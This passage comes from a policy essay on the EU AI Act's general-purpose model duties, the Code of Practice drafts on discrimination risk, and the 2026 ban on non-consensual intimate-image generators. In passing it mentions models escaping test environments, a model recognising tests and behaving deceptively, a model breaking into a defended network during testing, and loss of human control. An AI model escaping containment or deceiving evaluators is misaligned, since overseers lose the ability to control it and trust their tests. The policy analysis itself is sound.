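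For OpenAI and Anthropic, that would mean checking their replies against other evidence, such as Hugging Face's logs, before deciding what to do about the incidents. If the replies are complete and accurate, the Office could seek binding commitments to preserve logs and report every escape from a test environment, including harmless ones. If a company's replies are incomplete or misleading, the Office could fine it for the replies alone. The company could still contest whether the Act covers its tests, but it would be harder to argue that the research exemption allows it to mislead the regulator.

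## Whether the duties mainly address present harms

For most general-purpose models, the Act's duties mainly address present harms, but for the few frontier models they don't. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model and deals mostly with problems that people already have, though it does much more for authors and publishers than for people who face discrimination or find fake nudes of themselves online. Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models and is mainly about severe risks, some of which have never materialised. The AI Office made the same division when it sent its first questions to developers in August 2026, with safety in one set and copyright and transparency in another.

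### The duties sorted by harm

| Duty | Harm it targets | Already happening? | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | None in particular | – | A file that includes test results, which officials can request |
| Information for companies building on the model (53) | Faults in their products | Yes | Documents for those companies |
| Copyright policy (53) | Use of protected works without permission | Yes | A written policy |
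| Summary of training content (53) | Mainly the same | Yes | A public summary |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing (55) | Systemic risks | Some are | Test results |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (55) | Systemic risks | Some are | A Model Report, under the Code |
| Serious-incident reports (55) | Harm to which a model has contributed | Yes, by definition | Reports to the AI Office |
| Cybersecurity (55) | Theft or leaking of the model | Occasionally | A description of the security measures, under the Code |

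Under the exemption for freely licensed models, a developer may need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, even if its model is a popular base for apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes.

Article 53 requires providers to document the tests they ran, but it doesn't require them to test for bias. The third draft of the Code of Practice, from March 2025, asked providers to record how they looked for biases and abuse images in their training data. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that providers could withhold those records from companies building on the model. A firm using the model to make hiring software would have had to look for bias itself, without knowing what the provider had found.

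Even the copyright duties drew complaints from the rightsholders they were meant to protect. News Media Europe, which represents publishers, told Euronews (2025) that copyright law requires lawful access, not just "best efforts" to ensure it.

### How discrimination became optional

Article 55 does not specify which systemic risks a provider must assess, so the drafters of the Code had to choose. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected from the first draft of November 2024, complaining that the drafters had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current risks to fundamental rights for which there was evidence (CDT, 2024).

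The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to cover five risks. Four were close to those in the final Code, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many organisations make important decisions with the same biased model. Signatories only had to consider other risks to fundamental rights, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

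The third draft also made discrimination an optional risk. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad". Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT, and Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The drafters had kept four risks mandatory and made nearly all the others optional. The optional list, as reproduced in the paper, also includes major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure and financial stability, so the drafters were not simply ranking safety above rights.

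One of the drafters' reasons was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Campaigners replied in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This is a good reply, because a law changes very little if it requires only what companies already do.

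The drafters also argued that other laws dealt with these risks better. CDT went through the laws they named and found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules for systems** cover a product built on a model only if the product itself falls into a regulated category. Even then, its maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving adequate information, which may not include a bias inside someone else's model.
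- **The GDPR** covers some models and not others, depending on whether personal data can be recovered from them, and authorities have to decide this case by case.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

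The drafters' best argument came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small image generator can make a fake nude, and discrimination was a problem in much simpler software, so neither harm requires such a model.

The Act's lead negotiators disagreed, arguing in a letter to Virkkunen, which Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite, that wide use alone can make a risk systemic. The Act gives them some support, because the Commission can consider the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic-risk model. On the drafters' reading, the provider of a model designated for its popularity could ignore the harms that come from that popularity. CDT also disputed the idea that rights risks are unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood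 African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

The drafters have the stronger case on the wording, because "specific to" is a condition in the binding definition and the negotiators' accounts of what they meant can't remove it. But the condition doesn't justify leaving discrimination out altogether. A bias that grows or becomes harder to see as models improve could meet the definition, and a company can't know whether it does without checking.

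### What the final Code did

The final Code, published in July 2025, restored part of what the third draft had removed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces it, signatories must draw on a list of examples when they compile the risks their model could pose. The list includes non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. An essential characteristic of a systemic risk is still that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

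| Version | Discrimination | Abuse material and intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Must consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Must consider, may then drop | Must consider, may then drop |

A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that weaker models also discriminate, and drop it from its list of risks, but it can't do the same with hacking. If it keeps discrimination on the list, it has to set a limit on acceptable risk, though it can define that limit without measurable tiers if they aren't suitable.

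The final code of practice for general-purpose AI did not fully satisfy negotiators, campaigners or industry. Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators, told the IAPP that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that "model providers obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the campaign group WITNESS, called the text more balanced than the earlier drafts but said it still put companies' interests first. The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2025) complained of "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

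The Commission has since described the duties more broadly than the Code does. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four specified risks. A signatory that dropped every rights risk from its list might have to explain why.

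### Two complaints about the same law

Rights groups complain that catastrophic risks have drawn attention away from harms that already have victims. In their joint letter, the campaigners warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified, so nobody else would have to check for discrimination if the company left it out. The final Code has the same weakness, because it requires outside evaluation only for the systemic risks that the company has identified or that the Code specifies.

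People who worry most about catastrophe can object, conversely, that a law modelled on product safety can't reach the risks they care about. A recall works when a few early injuries show that many more are likely. If a model helped someone release an engineered pathogen, withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the outbreak. The maximum fine is also 3 per cent of turnover, however large the loss a breach leads to.

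The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter share some of this concern. They call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but in the statement they published with it, they list what they think is missing. They wanted a safety unit of 100 people, while the AI Office had 38 in July 2026, and they warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models, and to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

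Both complaints are partly right, but their remedies conflict. If a unit of 38 people also had to review every model's assessment of privacy and discrimination, it would have less time for hacking and pathogens. Article 55 addresses the second complaint by requiring companies to assess and reduce risks before release, so it doesn't rely on recalls alone. The parts of product law that apply only after a sale or an injury fit catastrophic risks worst, and legislators could change those parts and keep the rest.

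The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also signed the joint letter, compares general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every car that uses it. The comparison supports the rights groups' argument at least as well as the safety camp's, since a bias in a model can spread to thousands of products, just as an engine fault can spread to many cars.

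### The 2026 ban on intimate-image systems

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The Commission could use the Digital Services Act because X is a very large platform as well as an AI provider. As CDT had warned, that law would have been little help against a company that offered only an image generator.

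Legislators responded with a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Under the European Union's amendment, nobody may sell an AI system that makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material, if either of two conditions is met. The wording distinguishes cases like these:

- An app that advertises "undress any photo" breaks the ban, because making such images is its purpose.
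- A general image generator breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards.
- A generator with good filters stays legal even if somebody occasionally gets round them, but the provider has to correct misuse that it sees or that others report.

The ban on *using* such a system covers deployers who use it to make the prohibited material. The Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI outside their work, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls under criminal law instead.

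An official can check a suspected product as a toy inspector would, by opening the app and trying it. Testing for child abuse material could itself be a crime, so the amendment allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. The ban has limits as a rule for general-purpose models. It applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's parameters may fall outside it. The amendment also expressly states that it shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

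Only some of the other changes in 2026 shift the focus towards present harms. Since August, chatbots have had to identify themselves and deployers have had to label deepfakes. But Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that AI has "significant persuasive power, even when users know they're talking to a chatbot", so a label addresses only part of the problem. The rules requiring makers of hiring and credit software to deal with bias don't apply until December 2027. Regulators can therefore already enforce a company's duty to assess whether its frontier model could escape human control, but not yet its customer's duty to check a hiring tool for bias.

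The amendment's new article lets companies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias in general-purpose models. But this "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection".

### Why cyberattacks belong to both categories

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had a victim, so it was a present harm. Experts cited by Soares also saw in it both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks, two of the severe risks that policymakers had long discussed. Separating present harms from severe risks would not have helped anyone decide how to respond to the intrusion.

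Hacking is hard to divide into ordinary crime and large-scale harm because both can depend on the same capability. In the UK institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a defended office network at a median cost of $168. If real networks were as easy to break into, a criminal with $10,000 could break into about 60. One break-in at a dentist's office is an ordinary crime, but 60 at hospitals in the same week could be a national emergency. The Code's definition covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks, but testing a model's hacking ability is useful against small attacks too.

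Other risks are easier to separate into present harms and possible catastrophes. Fake nudes can ruin a person's life, but even many of them would not be a catastrophe of the kind the drafters had in mind. An AI-designed pandemic has no smaller form that is hurting people now, so testing models for that risk does little for today's victims.

The 2025 dispute conflated three questions about a harm: whether it has already happened, how bad it could become and whether it takes a frontier model to cause it. Campaigners stressed the first and the drafters relied on the third. AI-assisted hacking has happened, could become catastrophic and gets worse as models improve, so both sides have reason to want models tested for it. Fake nudes have also happened, but they can be made without a frontier model, so a ban on the products that generate them suits the problem better than a duty on a few leading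 developers.

### Naming a risk, looking for it and finding it

People who say the AI Act "covers" discrimination or loss of control often don't distinguish between naming a risk, requiring someone to look for it, and giving them a method that works. A law can do each of these without doing the next.

| Risk | Do the rules name it? | Must someone look for it? | Can they find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
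| Sexual images without consent | Yes, in the 2026 ban | In effect, since providers need adequate safeguards | Usually, by trying the product |
| Discrimination | Yes, in the Code and the Act's recitals | Signatories must consider it but may drop it | Often, by comparing similar cases |
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes, if they follow the Code | Yes, though a low score proves little |
| Deceptive behaviour | Yes, as a source of risk | Partly, as a threat to the validity of tests | Sometimes, if the model doesn't recognise the test |
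| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if they follow the Code | Only some warning signs |

The second and third columns cover law, which could change with a vote or a new version of the Code, while the last covers science. The last column also shows that the Code makes it easiest to drop some of the risks that testers are best at finding.

Discrimination is easier to find partly because it is frequent. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 job applications written in one dialect and the same 1,000 in another. The model recommends 60 per cent of the first group for interview and 50 per cent of the second. If the model treated the dialects alike, the difference would typically vary by chance by about

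√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A gap of ten points is about four and a half times that, and chance would produce one so large less than once in 100,000 tests. By contrast, 1,000 clean trials for a rare and dangerous failure would still leave open a rate of 3 in 1,000. The dialect test isn't perfect, because the tester has to think of dialect in the first place, and a model may show its bias only in tasks that nobody tried.

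Public benchmarks had the same imbalance in 2025, with tens of thousands of questions related to bias and none on evading human oversight. This imbalance was a poor reason to make checks for discrimination optional or to drop the duty on loss of control. Checking for discrimination would have cost companies little, and companies have less incentive to develop better tests for loss of control if they don't have to look for it.

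The AI Office could address discrimination without new legislation by asking each signatory which of the Code's examples of rights risks it considered, which it dropped, and what evidence it had that the risk was no greater in its model than in weaker ones. Signatories already have to assess loss of control, so funding research into better tests would achieve more there than adding another duty to the Code.
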